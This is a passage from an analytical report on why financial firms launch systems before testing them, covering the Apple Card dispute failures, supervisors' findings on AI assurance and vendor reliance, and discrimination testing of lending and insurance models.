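Apple and Goldman introduced the card on 20 August 2019, 172 days after the 1 March target. If the contract counted 90-day periods from that target, the second would have ended eight days after the launch. The CFPB did not say how the periods ran, who had caused the delay or whether Apple claimed any money, so the timing may be a coincidence.

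Presentations before the launch warned Goldman's board that there were "tight timelines", that the bank was outsourcing a large customer contact centre for the first time, and that customer numbers could grow faster than for any earlier credit card. On 16 August, four days before the launch, the board heard the results of an outside assessment of the card's readiness. It found "no significant impediments to launch", but also that the disputes system was "not fully ready" because of technological problems.

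Customers soon began to dispute transactions, and Goldman's systems, procedures and staff often failed. Between August 2019 and at least December 2021, Goldman failed to send about 157,000 acknowledgements of billing complaints on time or at all, and it did not send about 145,000 letters explaining the outcome. In tens of thousands of cases, customers reported an unauthorised payment and Goldman held them liable without first investigating properly. It also sent credit reference agencies hundreds of negative reports about amounts still in dispute.

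The board could have delayed the launch or asked for a smaller one while staff finished the disputes system. In its findings, the bureau does not explain why the board did neither. The directors may have relied on the readiness assessment's reassuring overall verdict and treated the disputes system as a detail. A bank that judges an AI product by its combined test scores can likewise launch one that fails on complaints or fraud reports, if strong scores on common questions hide the failure.

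Rohit Chopra, the bureau's director at the time, was more direct. In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*, he argued that Goldman's board knew about the problems and went ahead because of the delay penalty. This is the clearest official statement in any of the three cases that a financial penalty for delay led a bank to launch an unready system. But it comes from a speech to reporters, and in its order the bureau wrote only that the clause "incentivized" an earlier introduction. Goldman settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested either version.

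Chopra also pointed out that Goldman had little experience of consumer banking. It might therefore have underestimated the work of handling disputes even if there had been no penalty clause.

### A later Apple Card failure with no launch date

In June 2020, almost a year after the launch, Apple added a second form for customers who reported certain kinds of problem. If a customer did not complete it, Apple failed to pass the complaint to Goldman, and neither company investigated. This happened to tens of thousands of complaints, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple.

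A tester could have found the fault by reporting a problem, leaving the second form blank and checking whether the complaint reached Goldman. Apple proposed and designed the form. The bureau mentioned no deadline for this change and no penalty for delaying it. The case suggests that launch pressure does not explain every missing test, since companies also fail to test routine changes without time pressure.

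In October 2024 the CFPB ordered Goldman to pay a $45m penalty and at least $19.8m in redress, and Apple to pay a $25m penalty, according to its case summary, *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*. These sums also covered a separate matter, in which both companies had misled customers about interest-free instalments for Apple devices. The bureau also ordered each company to test any material change to its dispute handling before introducing it. Goldman had to submit a compliance plan at least 90 days before offering US consumers another credit card of its own.

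Apple's obligation under its consent order lasted 11 months. Like Goldman, Apple had settled without admitting the findings, and the CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) ended the order early, after Apple had paid its penalty. The bureau was closing a series of cases ahead of expected staff cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early*. A company that expects an order to end early has less reason to build permanent testing procedures.

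### Competition or poor management?

One way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether launching early made financial sense for the firm. If it did because other people would bear much of the damage, the firm's incentives are enough to explain the launch, and competition may be part of those incentives. If the firm itself could expect to lose money, somebody probably misjudged the risk or put their own interests ahead of the firm's.

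Another six months on Lloyds' system would have cost TSB about £50m in fees, while the failure cost it £330m plus the £48.65m fine. Waiting would therefore have paid for itself if it had reduced the chance of such a failure by more than about 13 percentage points. Careful testing could probably have achieved at least that, because one of the two data centres was untested and five million customers were moving at once. The calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the project team together for longer, but TSB's decision not to wait still looks like a financial mistake.

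For Goldman, by contrast, another 90 days' delay could have cost $25m, while the penalty and redress came to about $65m five years later. To pay for itself, the delay would have had to cut the chance of that outcome by about 39 percentage points, or more if Goldman discounted future costs. More testing of the disputes system would not have prevented the part of the penalty that related to instalments. The failures may also have caused Goldman other losses, including the cost of correcting them, which would strengthen the case for delay. Even so, the contract could have made an early launch reasonable for Goldman while customers suffered much of the harm.

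People in JPMorgan's investment office needed a lower VaR reading within weeks, and a quick approval solved that immediate problem. The bank as a whole could not plausibly have saved enough capital to justify hiding the risk of a $6.2bn loss. Competition with other banks is not needed to explain this conflict between the office and the rest of the bank.

These calculations use losses that managers did not know in advance. TSB's executives may have thought a serious failure was very unlikely, partly because the tests that would have shown otherwise had not taken place. A firm that tests too little has poor information about how much more testing it needs, so even managers who weigh the costs carefully can launch too soon.

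Of the three failures, the Apple Card is the one where competition most plausibly led to the launch deadline. Banks that want to work with a company as large as Apple have a reason to offer attractive terms, such as a promise to pay for delays. If Goldman accepted that clause to beat other banks, the deadline resulted from competition long before anyone tested the disputes system. The bureau's findings do not cover how Apple chose its partner, so this remains a possibility. Evidence from the negotiations would help, such as a rival bid with a later launch date or an earlier draft of the contract without the penalty.

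The same mechanism could affect AI projects. An insurer might promise a retailer an automated claims service by a fixed date, or a bank might keep paying for an old call-centre system until its chatbot is ready. Both firms set the cost of delay when they sign the contract, often before validators have seen the system. A researcher who studied only the final weeks of testing would see managers responding to a deadline and could miss the competition that produced it.

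JPMorgan Chase's takeover of Apple Card may soon provide a comparison with Goldman's launch. In November 2026 JPMorgan was preparing to become the card's issuer, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave*. It has far more experience with credit cards than Goldman had in 2019. If its contract contains a similar penalty for delay and the disputes system works from the first day, that would be evidence that poor management caused Goldman's failures.

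## What supervisors found about testing and reliance on vendors

Investigators examined JPMorgan, TSB and Apple Card after something had gone wrong. Supervisors can also inspect firms whose systems have not failed, which gives a fairer picture of ordinary testing. In 2026, supervisors in Australia and Britain reported that checks at banks, insurers and other financial firms were lagging behind the use of AI, and that firms often depended on what vendors told them.

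### Checks that lag behind deployment

In late 2025 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed how some of the largest of these firms were using AI. APRA (2026) reported the results in April in a letter to all the firms it regulates. APRA did not name the firms or say how many it had reviewed, and it described how common each weakness was with words such as "few" and "many", so the letter shows which problems it found repeatedly but not how often.

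All the firms were adopting AI, and many were trying it out or already using it to write software, sort insurance claims, process loan applications, stop fraud and deal with customers. APRA concluded that assurance, the work of checking that controls are effective, was not keeping pace. Many risk and internal audit teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly AI agents, automated decisions and AI-written code, so their work often lagged behind deployment.

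That finding bears directly on pre-deployment testing, but APRA did not distinguish cases where only internal audit was late from cases where the risk function was late too. Internal auditors usually examine a system after launch, so a late audit does not mean that anyone skipped a test. If the risk function was also late, customers were using systems that nobody independent had finished checking.

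APRA also found that many boards were enthusiastic about AI but were still acquiring the technical knowledge they needed to challenge managers about it. Directors relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. TSB's directors had made a similar mistake when they accepted an executive's assurance that the supplier was ready, and a vendor's presentation is even weaker evidence because the vendor wants to make a sale.

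Staff were using some AI tools outside the approved controls and without any testing. Many firms had no technical block to prevent this and relied only on written policies or after-the-fact detection.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers. It published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices, on 19 October. The examples came from meetings with industry, supervisory work and the FCA's AI Lab, whose programmes include AI Live Testing. Firms choose whether to take part in the AI Lab, so those that do may be more careful or more ambitious than average. According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the guidance covers customer treatment, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It helps firms apply existing rules and adds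 no special rules for AI.

According to a media alert reproduced in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026), the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, with governance lagging behind deployment. APRA's findings were similar. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms and that lawyers expected it to respond with tougher supervision and enforcement. The count does not show what share of firms had failings, and lawyers who advise on enforcement have a reason to predict more of it.

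The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published a week later, has firmer numbers. It is the fourth in a series the Bank runs with the FCA. It had 196 respondents, and 105 of them answered the full set of questions, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of those 105 firms, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, periodic reviews, or leakage tests, which check whether a system gives away confidential information. Firms were describing themselves to their own regulators, so the true figures may be lower.

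The survey also suggests that the work has grown quickly. Firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material in 2026, compared with 16% in 2024, but the number of such systems rose, so the total must have more than doubled. Some of the increase may come from a change in who responded, and the regulators warned against comparing the surveys directly. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, while almost half of the respondents had ten or fewer.

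### Single tests of systems that keep changing

APRA criticised firms for relying on point-in-time and sample-based checks. In a point-in-time check, validators test a system once and assume the result still holds months later. In a sample-based check, they read a small selection of its outputs. Both work reasonably well for a fixed formula, but an AI system can become less accurate as its inputs change. Few of the firms had continuous monitoring that would reveal this quickly.

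Small samples make such a decline hard to see. Suppose auditors read 200 chatbot conversations each quarter, and 1% of conversations contain a serious error. They should find about two, or about four if the error rate doubles. But they would find four or more about one time in seven even if the rate had not changed, so they could easily dismiss the result as bad luck.

In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that it had commissioned from Sheldon Mills. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the review also found that point-in-time validation is not enough, because general-purpose models can drift and degrade, and that firms need to keep checking a system throughout its life.

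Firms had said much the same to the Bank of England at three roundtables it held in late 2025, one with the biggest international banks, one with smaller and UK-focused banks, and one with insurers. The Bank of England (2026) reported that several participants thought traditional validation could not continue in its current form as generative and agentic AI spread. They wanted less emphasis on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, and more on testing results, monitoring and setting limits around the whole system.

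Monitoring after launch finds an error only once it has reached a customer, who may bear the loss. A firm in a hurry could still use monitoring to justify less testing before launch. APRA wants firms to assess a system's risks comprehensively before deployment and then monitor it in proportion to how critical it is.

### How buying a model weakens the buyer's tests

British firms increasingly buy AI instead of building it. Third parties supplied 17% of reported AI systems in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Among systems that firms rated highly material, the third-party share rose from 35% to 53% in two years (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

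A vendor that spends $500m on a language model can recover the cost by charging 1,000 firms $0.5m each, while a bank that built the same model would have to pay the whole amount. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the FCA linked the expected growth of third-party AI to more complex models and falling outsourcing costs. If one bank buys from a vendor, a rival that builds its own system has higher costs for the same service, so competition gives firms a reason to buy even if none of them wants to test less.

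A low purchase price also makes testing look expensive to managers who judge the cost of testing against that price. If validation costs $0.5m, it adds 5% to the cost of a system that the bank built for $10m, but 50% to the cost of one it bought for $1m. The bank would lose just as much from a failure in either case.

A bank that buys an AI system knows less about what it is testing. APRA noted that vendors increasingly embed AI in ordinary software, and that the buyer may be unable to see the underlying model, its training data or the vendor's own suppliers. This limits how well a firm can independently assess accuracy, bias and security. In the earlier model of testing time, this has the same effect as making the system harder to test.

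The vendor has its own test results, but they come from different questions than the ones the bank's customers ask. Suppose the vendor reports a 1% error rate on a set where 90% of questions are simple and 10% are complicated. The model gets 0.5% of the simple questions wrong and 5.5% of the complicated ones. At a bank where 40% of customers' questions are complicated, the same model will be wrong 2.5% of the time, two and a half times the rate the bank expected, even though the vendor reported its results honestly.

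British firms have told both the FCA and the Bank that they find it difficult to manage the risks of vendors' AI. MLex (2026) reported that the FCA spoke to about 140 firms during 2025, and that they found it a "challenge" to judge whether suppliers' AI activities fitted their own risk frameworks. In the 2026 survey, 54% of respondents chose applying model risk management to vendors' models as a governance difficulty, more than chose any other.

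A contract can give the buyer better access, but APRA found limited evidence of clauses on audit rights, model updates, incident reports or changes in how vendors handle data. Participants in the Bank's roundtables complained that negotiating with AI vendors was slow because the vendors varied in how well they knew the rules for regulated firms. A bank that insists on an audit right may therefore launch later than a rival that signs the vendor's standard terms. Several participants wanted the Bank to bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for vendors. If every contract included the same rights, no bank would launch later than its rivals because it had asked for them.

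Members of an expert group that advises the Bank of England said firms may have limited control over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice (*Artificial intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Short notice matters because a proper retest is slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the serious error rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a bank must grade about 2,300 answers before the update and 2,300 after it. At three minutes an answer, grading the second batch would take one person about three weeks. Asking the same questions both times reduces the number needed, but a bank with two days' notice will probably have to accept the update or switch the system off.

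These steps help explain why firms know much more about the AI they build than the AI they buy. In the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI they had built, compared with 24% for AI they had bought. For bought systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The last two figures add up to more than 100%, so some firms must have had deep knowledge of bought systems and also relied on vendors. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA's October guidance also warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers.

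A firm's knowledge of its important systems can therefore decline even if none of its teams becomes less careful. As a rough illustration, suppose that the survey's shares of firms were shares of systems, and that firms knew 24% of bought systems and 77% of in-house systems deeply in both 2024 and 2026. The shift towards buying would then have cut the share of highly material systems that firms knew deeply from 58% to 49%. This is some of the better evidence that oversight has weakened over time, although knowing a system well is not the same as testing it. The 2024 survey cannot confirm the estimate because its question was different. It found that 46% of firms only partly understood the AI they used.

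Relying on a vendor can be reasonable. A large vendor can employ more specialist testers than most banks, and it learns from failures at many customers. But the bank still needs a way to check the quality of the vendor's tests, and it has to run the tests that only it can run.

Government oversight of vendors does not replace those tests. The UK Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. That oversight covers the resilience of their services, not whether a bank's chatbot quotes the right overdraft fee.

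### A bank buys a customer-service model

Suppose a bank buys a language model to answer customers' questions about fees, cards and accounts. The vendor provides test scores, a security certificate and a demonstration. The bank can't see the code or training data, but it can test most of what its customers will experience.

| Possible failure | What the bank can test | What it needs from the vendor |
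|---|---|---|
| The model quotes the wrong fee | Ask real questions from past customers and compare the answers with the price list | Notice before the model changes |
| The answer depends on the wording or the day | Ask each question 20 times in different words | A version that stays the same for some months |
| Someone tricks it into revealing another customer's data | Let security staff attack a copy connected to invented accounts | Results of the vendor's security tests |
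| It misses a customer in distress | Send messages about bereavement, debt or illness and see whether a person takes over | Nothing |
| A complaint disappears | Make test complaints and follow each one to the complaints team | Logs of messages that failed to arrive |
| The vendor's service stops | Cut the connection and see whether customers reach staff | Its backup plans and a list of its suppliers |
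| The vendor keeps customers' messages | Very little | Contract terms on data and a right to audit |

A language model's training data may include the questions in a public test, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation. The bank's private questions avoid this problem as long as the vendor does not later use them for training.

Suppose the bank takes 1,000 past questions, removes customers' names and asks experienced staff to list the facts that each answer must contain. At three minutes each, grading the model's answers takes 50 hours. Listing the facts may take several times as long, but a small team could finish within a month. Even if the model made no errors in the test, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, as calculated earlier, so the bank should start with a small group of customers and keep checking.

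Only the last failure in the table would be almost impossible for the bank to test for. A bank that launched this system without checking the fees or following a test complaint could not blame the vendor's secrecy. To look for causes, inspectors could record the tests a firm could not run separately from those it could have run but didn't.

### Competition and other reasons for the gap

Competitive pressure to hurry could explain the gap between firms' use of AI and their checks on it. Inexperience, scarce skills and missing test methods would produce the same gap, and supervisors have more direct evidence for these. APRA found that some risk and audit teams lacked the necessary skills and that some firms treated AI as "just another technology". Participants in the Bank's roundtables described shortages of AI expertise and validation methods that no longer suited the systems.

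These problems explain why checks are slow or poor, but they don't fully explain why a firm launches a system before the checks are finished. A firm with too few validators could launch fewer systems. If it goes ahead anyway, its managers may have misjudged the risk, or they may have decided that waiting would cost too much, whether because of rivals, lost savings or impatient shareholders.

At the Bank's roundtables, participants said that cautious risk functions may delay the deployment of AI, but disagreed about whether that much caution was necessary. They gave two possible reasons for the caution, a shortage of expertise and a desire to be able to show full compliance with supervisors' expectations. Concern about supervisors can therefore delay a launch, at least in Britain, where the 2023 model risk principles apply to AI. US supervisors have since given firms less reason for this concern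 by leaving generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2. The Bank had called the meetings to learn what was holding back AI adoption, so participants were more likely to talk about delays than about tests they had skipped.

The 2026 survey also found that firms were cautious about the riskiest uses. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. Only 16% used agents for automated communication with customers, and no more than 9% used or planned to use them for activities such as making trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes. Agents for office work and coding were the most common. The limited use of agents in customer service suggests that fear of losing customers was not the main reason for adoption. However, firms may have found the largest savings elsewhere, and the share with agents that communicate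 with customers was set to reach 34% within a year.

Supervisors mention competition, but rarely as a cause of weak testing. APRA began its letter by warning that "failing to embrace AI may put businesses at a strategic disadvantage". It did not connect that disadvantage to the gaps in assurance it described later. The warning may even add to the pressure on directors to adopt AI quickly, although APRA also threatened enforcement against firms that fail to control the risks.

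The Mills Review, which a regulator commissioned, came closer to addressing the effect of competition. It considered a "technological arms race scenario" in which firms pursue growth above all else and treat regulatory penalties as one more expense, much like the firm in the earlier model of testing time. The review said that Britain's rules on senior managers could restrain such firms because they make individuals personally accountable, as the fine on TSB's former chief information officer showed. The scenario describes a possible future and is not a finding about how firms behave now.

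The review also recommends that the FCA develop its own ability to evaluate AI systems, so that it does not depend on assessments by firms and vendors, and that it publish the results. In a consumer study for the review, 30% of people named evidence of accuracy and reliability among the things that would matter most in deciding whether to use AI-enabled financial services. Customers cannot see that evidence today. If the FCA published test results for named products, firms could compete for customers on those results. The effect might be small, because people do not always act on what they say in surveys.

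According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the Mills Review also warned that AI may favour large established firms because much of its cost is fixed. Much of the cost of testing is fixed too. A $0.5m validation of a chatbot costs $0.10 per customer at a bank with five million customers and $10 per customer at a bank with 50,000. Pressure to save on testing should therefore be strongest at small firms, which also have the least power to demand audit rights from a large vendor. APRA reviewed only large firms, so its findings probably miss many of the firms where cost affects testing most.

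## Testing lending and insurance models for discrimination

A firm that needs to save money or launch quickly has more reasons to cut discrimination testing than most other tests. Testing a chatbot for wrong answers reduces complaints from a bank's own customers, whereas testing a credit model for discrimination mostly helps people the lender would otherwise reject or overcharge, few of whom would ever find out. The discrimination test brings in little revenue. It can also create legal trouble, because a plaintiff may obtain the results and use them to show that managers knew of a problem. If the testers find a fairer model, the lender may have to accept slightly worse predictions.

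### Disparate impact and the search for a fairer model

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional or explicit discrimination, from disparate impact, which occurs when a rule or model that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group. Using race as an input to a credit model is disparate treatment. A model that ignores race can still have a disparate impact if its inputs correlate with race.

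Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) applies the traditional three-step legal test for disparate impact to credit models. Testers first check whether the model puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. Unequal outcomes alone do not break the law, but if testers find such a disadvantage, the lender has to show that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting defaults. The last step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that would serve the same need with less harm to the group.

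The usual measure for approval decisions is the adverse impact ratio, the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 48% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.48/0.60 = 0.80. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, used a stricter threshold of 0.90 when it tested the online lender Upstart's model.

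Testers also check whether chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap of 12 percentage points would almost never arise by chance. With 100 in each group, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in eleven, so a small lender may not be able to tell whether it has a problem. Testers often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses, which adds uncertainty. Relman Colfax left some groups, including Native Americans, out of its tests because the estimates were too unreliable.

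To search for a less discriminatory alternative, testers remove or combine inputs, change the model's settings and retrain it, often hundreds of times. They record the accuracy and adverse impact ratio of each version. They reject any version that fails ordinary validation, creates a new disparity for another group, or predicts much less accurately for one group than the original model did.

The figures below are illustrative. A lender has 10,000 applicants a year, 2,000 of them from the protected group, and wants to make the same number of loans with either model.

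| | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, protected group | 48% | 52.9% |
| Approval rate, other applicants | 60% | 58.8% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Loans approved | 5,760 | 5,760 |
| AUC | 0.790 | 0.785 |
| Expected defaults | 230 | 236 |

With the alternative model, the lender lends to 98 more people from the protected group and 98 fewer from the other group. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, falls by 0.005, and the lender expects six more defaults. If each default costs $6,000, the fairer model costs the lender $36,000 a year.

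The search itself may cost more than that. If each week of delay costs $20,000, a four-week search costs $80,000, plus the testers' time. A lender could avoid most of the delay by running the search alongside its other tests, but it would have to plan for this from the start.

### Earnest's untested models

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5m to settle allegations about its lending, including that it had failed to test its AI models for disparate impact (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest had used such models since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).

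One input was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. An applicant with a good income could lose points because other borrowers from the same college had not repaid their loans. The office alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be denied or given worse terms on one loan product. It also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary decisions by its staff, which a model may learn to repeat.

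A tester could have checked for the first problem by scoring past applications with and without the college default rate, then comparing the adverse impact ratio and accuracy of the two sets of scores. Earnest had its own models and data, so it did not face the obstacles a bank faces with a vendor's language model.

Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate and a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. It must also write policies for its use of AI, set up a governance structure and report regularly to the attorney general. The settlement requires annual fair lending tests, according to the *National Law Review*'s *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*.

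In its announcement, the attorney general's office did not allege that Earnest had skipped the tests to save money or keep up with rivals. Poor compliance could explain the failure just as well. But the size of the payment suggests how weak the financial motive to test can be. If testing cost a lender $200,000 a year, it would have to cut the annual chance of a $2.5m settlement by more than eight percentage points to save more than it cost. Massachusetts was among the first states to combine a payment with such extensive required changes in a case of this kind, so a lender might reasonably have thought the chance of such a settlement was much lower than 8%. The calculation leaves out legal fees, damage to the lender's reputation and the cost of changing its models later.

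### Upstart and the price of accuracy

Upstart runs an online platform through which banks and investors make loans. Its machine-learning model considers applicants' education as well as their finances. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. In December it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund that Relman Colfax would test the model as an independent monitor.

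Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It adjusted the income figures so that colleges where most students belonged to one minority group were, on average, equal to the rest.

Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single input to Upstart's model was a close proxy for race, meaning an input that was useful to the model mainly because it was correlated with race. But the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, so the firm searched for alternative models. It found one that would probably have been acceptable, but Upstart had updated its own model before the firm finished its analysis. An outside tester can easily fall behind a lender that updates its model often. Relman Colfax therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same methods to later versions.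 Upstart adopted nearly all of the firm's recommendations, including better disparate impact tests before every update.

Upstart and Relman Colfax could not agree on how much accuracy Upstart should give up for a fairer model. Upstart measures the error in its model's predictions of default and early repayment with a single score. To estimate the score, it splits its past loans into several parts, trains the model on all but one and tests it on the one left out, then repeats this for each part. The score varies from part to part. Relman Colfax calculated that with five parts, the average score had a standard error of 10 points. It proposed accepting a fairer model if its average error was within 10 points of the current model's, arguing that Upstart already accepted that much uncertainty whenever it launched a model.

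Upstart compares two models' scores on the same loans. Suppose a fairer model scores five points worse on every part of the loan data. Upstart would conclude that it is less accurate, while Relman Colfax would conclude that it is close enough. Upstart's method is better at detecting which model is more accurate, because using the same loans for both cancels out much of the random variation. It does not show whether a five-point difference matters to the business.

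Relman Colfax trained two simpler models on older loans to test whether a fairer model's loss of accuracy in development persists in use. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse than the other model's. On loans from early 2019, after the training period, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the fairer model did better on two of the five parts. This suggests that a loss of accuracy in development may mostly disappear in use. However, the testers had used later data to choose which inputs to remove, and they had no repayment records for rejected applicants. The firm advised some caution.

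Upstart argued that it depended on funding from lenders and investors who care a great deal about accuracy. This is a competitive reason to resist the fairer model, since investors who expect worse predictions can invest elsewhere. Relman Colfax estimated that a fairer model would probably benefit Upstart directly but could hurt it indirectly by affecting its lenders and investors.

Relman Colfax also warned that a lender that accepts only alternatives as accurate as its current model will rarely adopt one, because it has already tuned that model for accuracy. Its testing could then become "window-dressing". Some other lenders accept a fall of up to 5% in their accuracy measure. Upstart usually updates its model only if the error falls by at least one point, which suggests that smaller differences matter little to it. But Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. Upstart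 said its own approach could substantially reduce the gap in approvals, but Relman Colfax did not check this claim.

Upstart had developed a new search method, in which a second model looks for disparities and helps to reduce them. Citing operational costs, it planned to use this method against disparate impact only when the ratio fell below 0.80, and to use a more traditional search for most ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. Relman Colfax wanted Upstart to use the new method in both cases if the method worked well. This is unusually direct evidence that cost can limit a test for discrimination. Upstart had volunteered for outside scrutiny, so lenders that nobody monitors may search less.

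### Insurance prices

Adverse impact ratios are less useful in insurance, where the main difference between customers is often the price they pay. Testers can instead use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average prices divided by the standard deviation of all prices. If one group pays an average of $1,650 for car insurance, another pays $1,500 and the standard deviation is $600, the result is 0.25. Relman Colfax investigated differences in Upstart's interest rates only if the figure exceeded 0.30. An insurer using the same threshold would not investigate the 10% price gap in this example.

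State regulators supervise US insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has surveyed car, home, life and health insurers about how they use and govern AI. Surveys are a limited measure of testing, because an insurer that reports testing for bias may have calculated one ratio at launch or run a full search for alternatives. Regulators learn more if they can ask for the test results.

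The NAIC has developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool to help state regulators examine insurers' use of AI. Twelve states were to try it between March and September 2026, according to Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*. The states used it to examine insurers' finances and treatment of customers, and in more general inquiries (NAIC meeting summary, 2026). Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* reports that the pilot mainly assesses possible harm to consumers, including inaccurate decisions and discrimination.

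The tool helps regulators find out what insurers do, but its shared questions do not set a minimum amount of testing, and the NAIC cannot make states use it. At a December 2025 meeting, a trade association representative said the industry was united in seeing no need for a model law on AI, a common text that each state could adopt (NAIC, 2025). Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reported that the working group expected to publish a revised version of the tool for comment in September.

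Colorado, one of the twelve states, has its own law, Senate Bill 21-169, which bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race or other protected characteristics. Insurers must have a system for detecting such discrimination and report the results to the state's insurance commissioner, who writes detailed rules for each type of insurance.

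Under the Colorado law, a worse outcome for a protected group can be lawful if it reasonably reflects the insurer's costs. If the group that pays 10% more for car insurance also costs 6% more in claims, the insurer has to explain the remaining difference. The lending test goes further in one respect, because a lender with a good business reason for a disparity may still have to adopt a fairer model that works equally well. But Colorado's law reduces the competitive disadvantage of testing, because rivals selling the same insurance in the state have to test too.

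### Federal agencies drop disparate impact

The main US law against lending discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the CFPB implements through rules called Regulation B. For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The CFPB removed the test in April 2026, effective 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

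Intentional discrimination remains illegal, as does deliberately using a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for race. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact when it supervised lenders or brought cases, the law firm Venable noted in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). By August, the Federal Trade Commission, which oversees many nonbank lenders, had also stopped enforcing disparate impact, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

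Lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises them not to abandon disparate impact analysis altogether. The legal motive to test has probably fallen most for credit cards, personal loans and student loans in states whose laws don't allow such claims. In the earlier model of testing time, a firm cuts its testing from 11.9 weeks to 5.8 when the share of the loss it expects to bear from a failure falls from 50% to 20%.

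The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a lawsuit that seeks to overturn the CFPB's rule, provides some evidence that lenders have already cut back. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for bias, and both allege that clients reduced their spending in response to the rule. SolasAI also alleges that other firms paused talks about hiring it and that it had to delay raising capital.

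The two companies have a direct interest in these claims, since they lose business under the rule and have to show the court that it harmed them. Relman Colfax represents the plaintiffs, and BLDS worked with that firm on the Upstart tests. The two companies gave no figures, and some clients may have moved the work to their own staff. Even so, records confirming the cuts would be better evidence of a decline in testing than most surveys, because they would cover the same lenders before and after a known change.

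That decline would result mainly from weaker liability, but competition could make it larger. Without the rule, the lender in the worked example bears the cost of six extra defaults while its rivals can choose not to look for a fairer model.

### The case for and against the change

The CFPB's main argument is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is best read as covering only intentional discrimination. It also points out that the Supreme Court has not allowed disparate impact claims under every anti-discrimination law, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). The plaintiffs reply that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that the Supreme Court used the same words when it recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971. They add that Congress rejected bills in 1995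 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination.

A second argument is that trying to reduce disparate impact can lead to unequal treatment. A lender that chooses between two models by comparing their effects on Black and white applicants is taking race into account. The plaintiffs answer that their tests do not lead lenders to treat similar individuals differently because of race. In the worked example, the alternative model would give two applicants with identical finances the same score whatever their race, but the lender would have chosen that model partly for its effect on racial groups.

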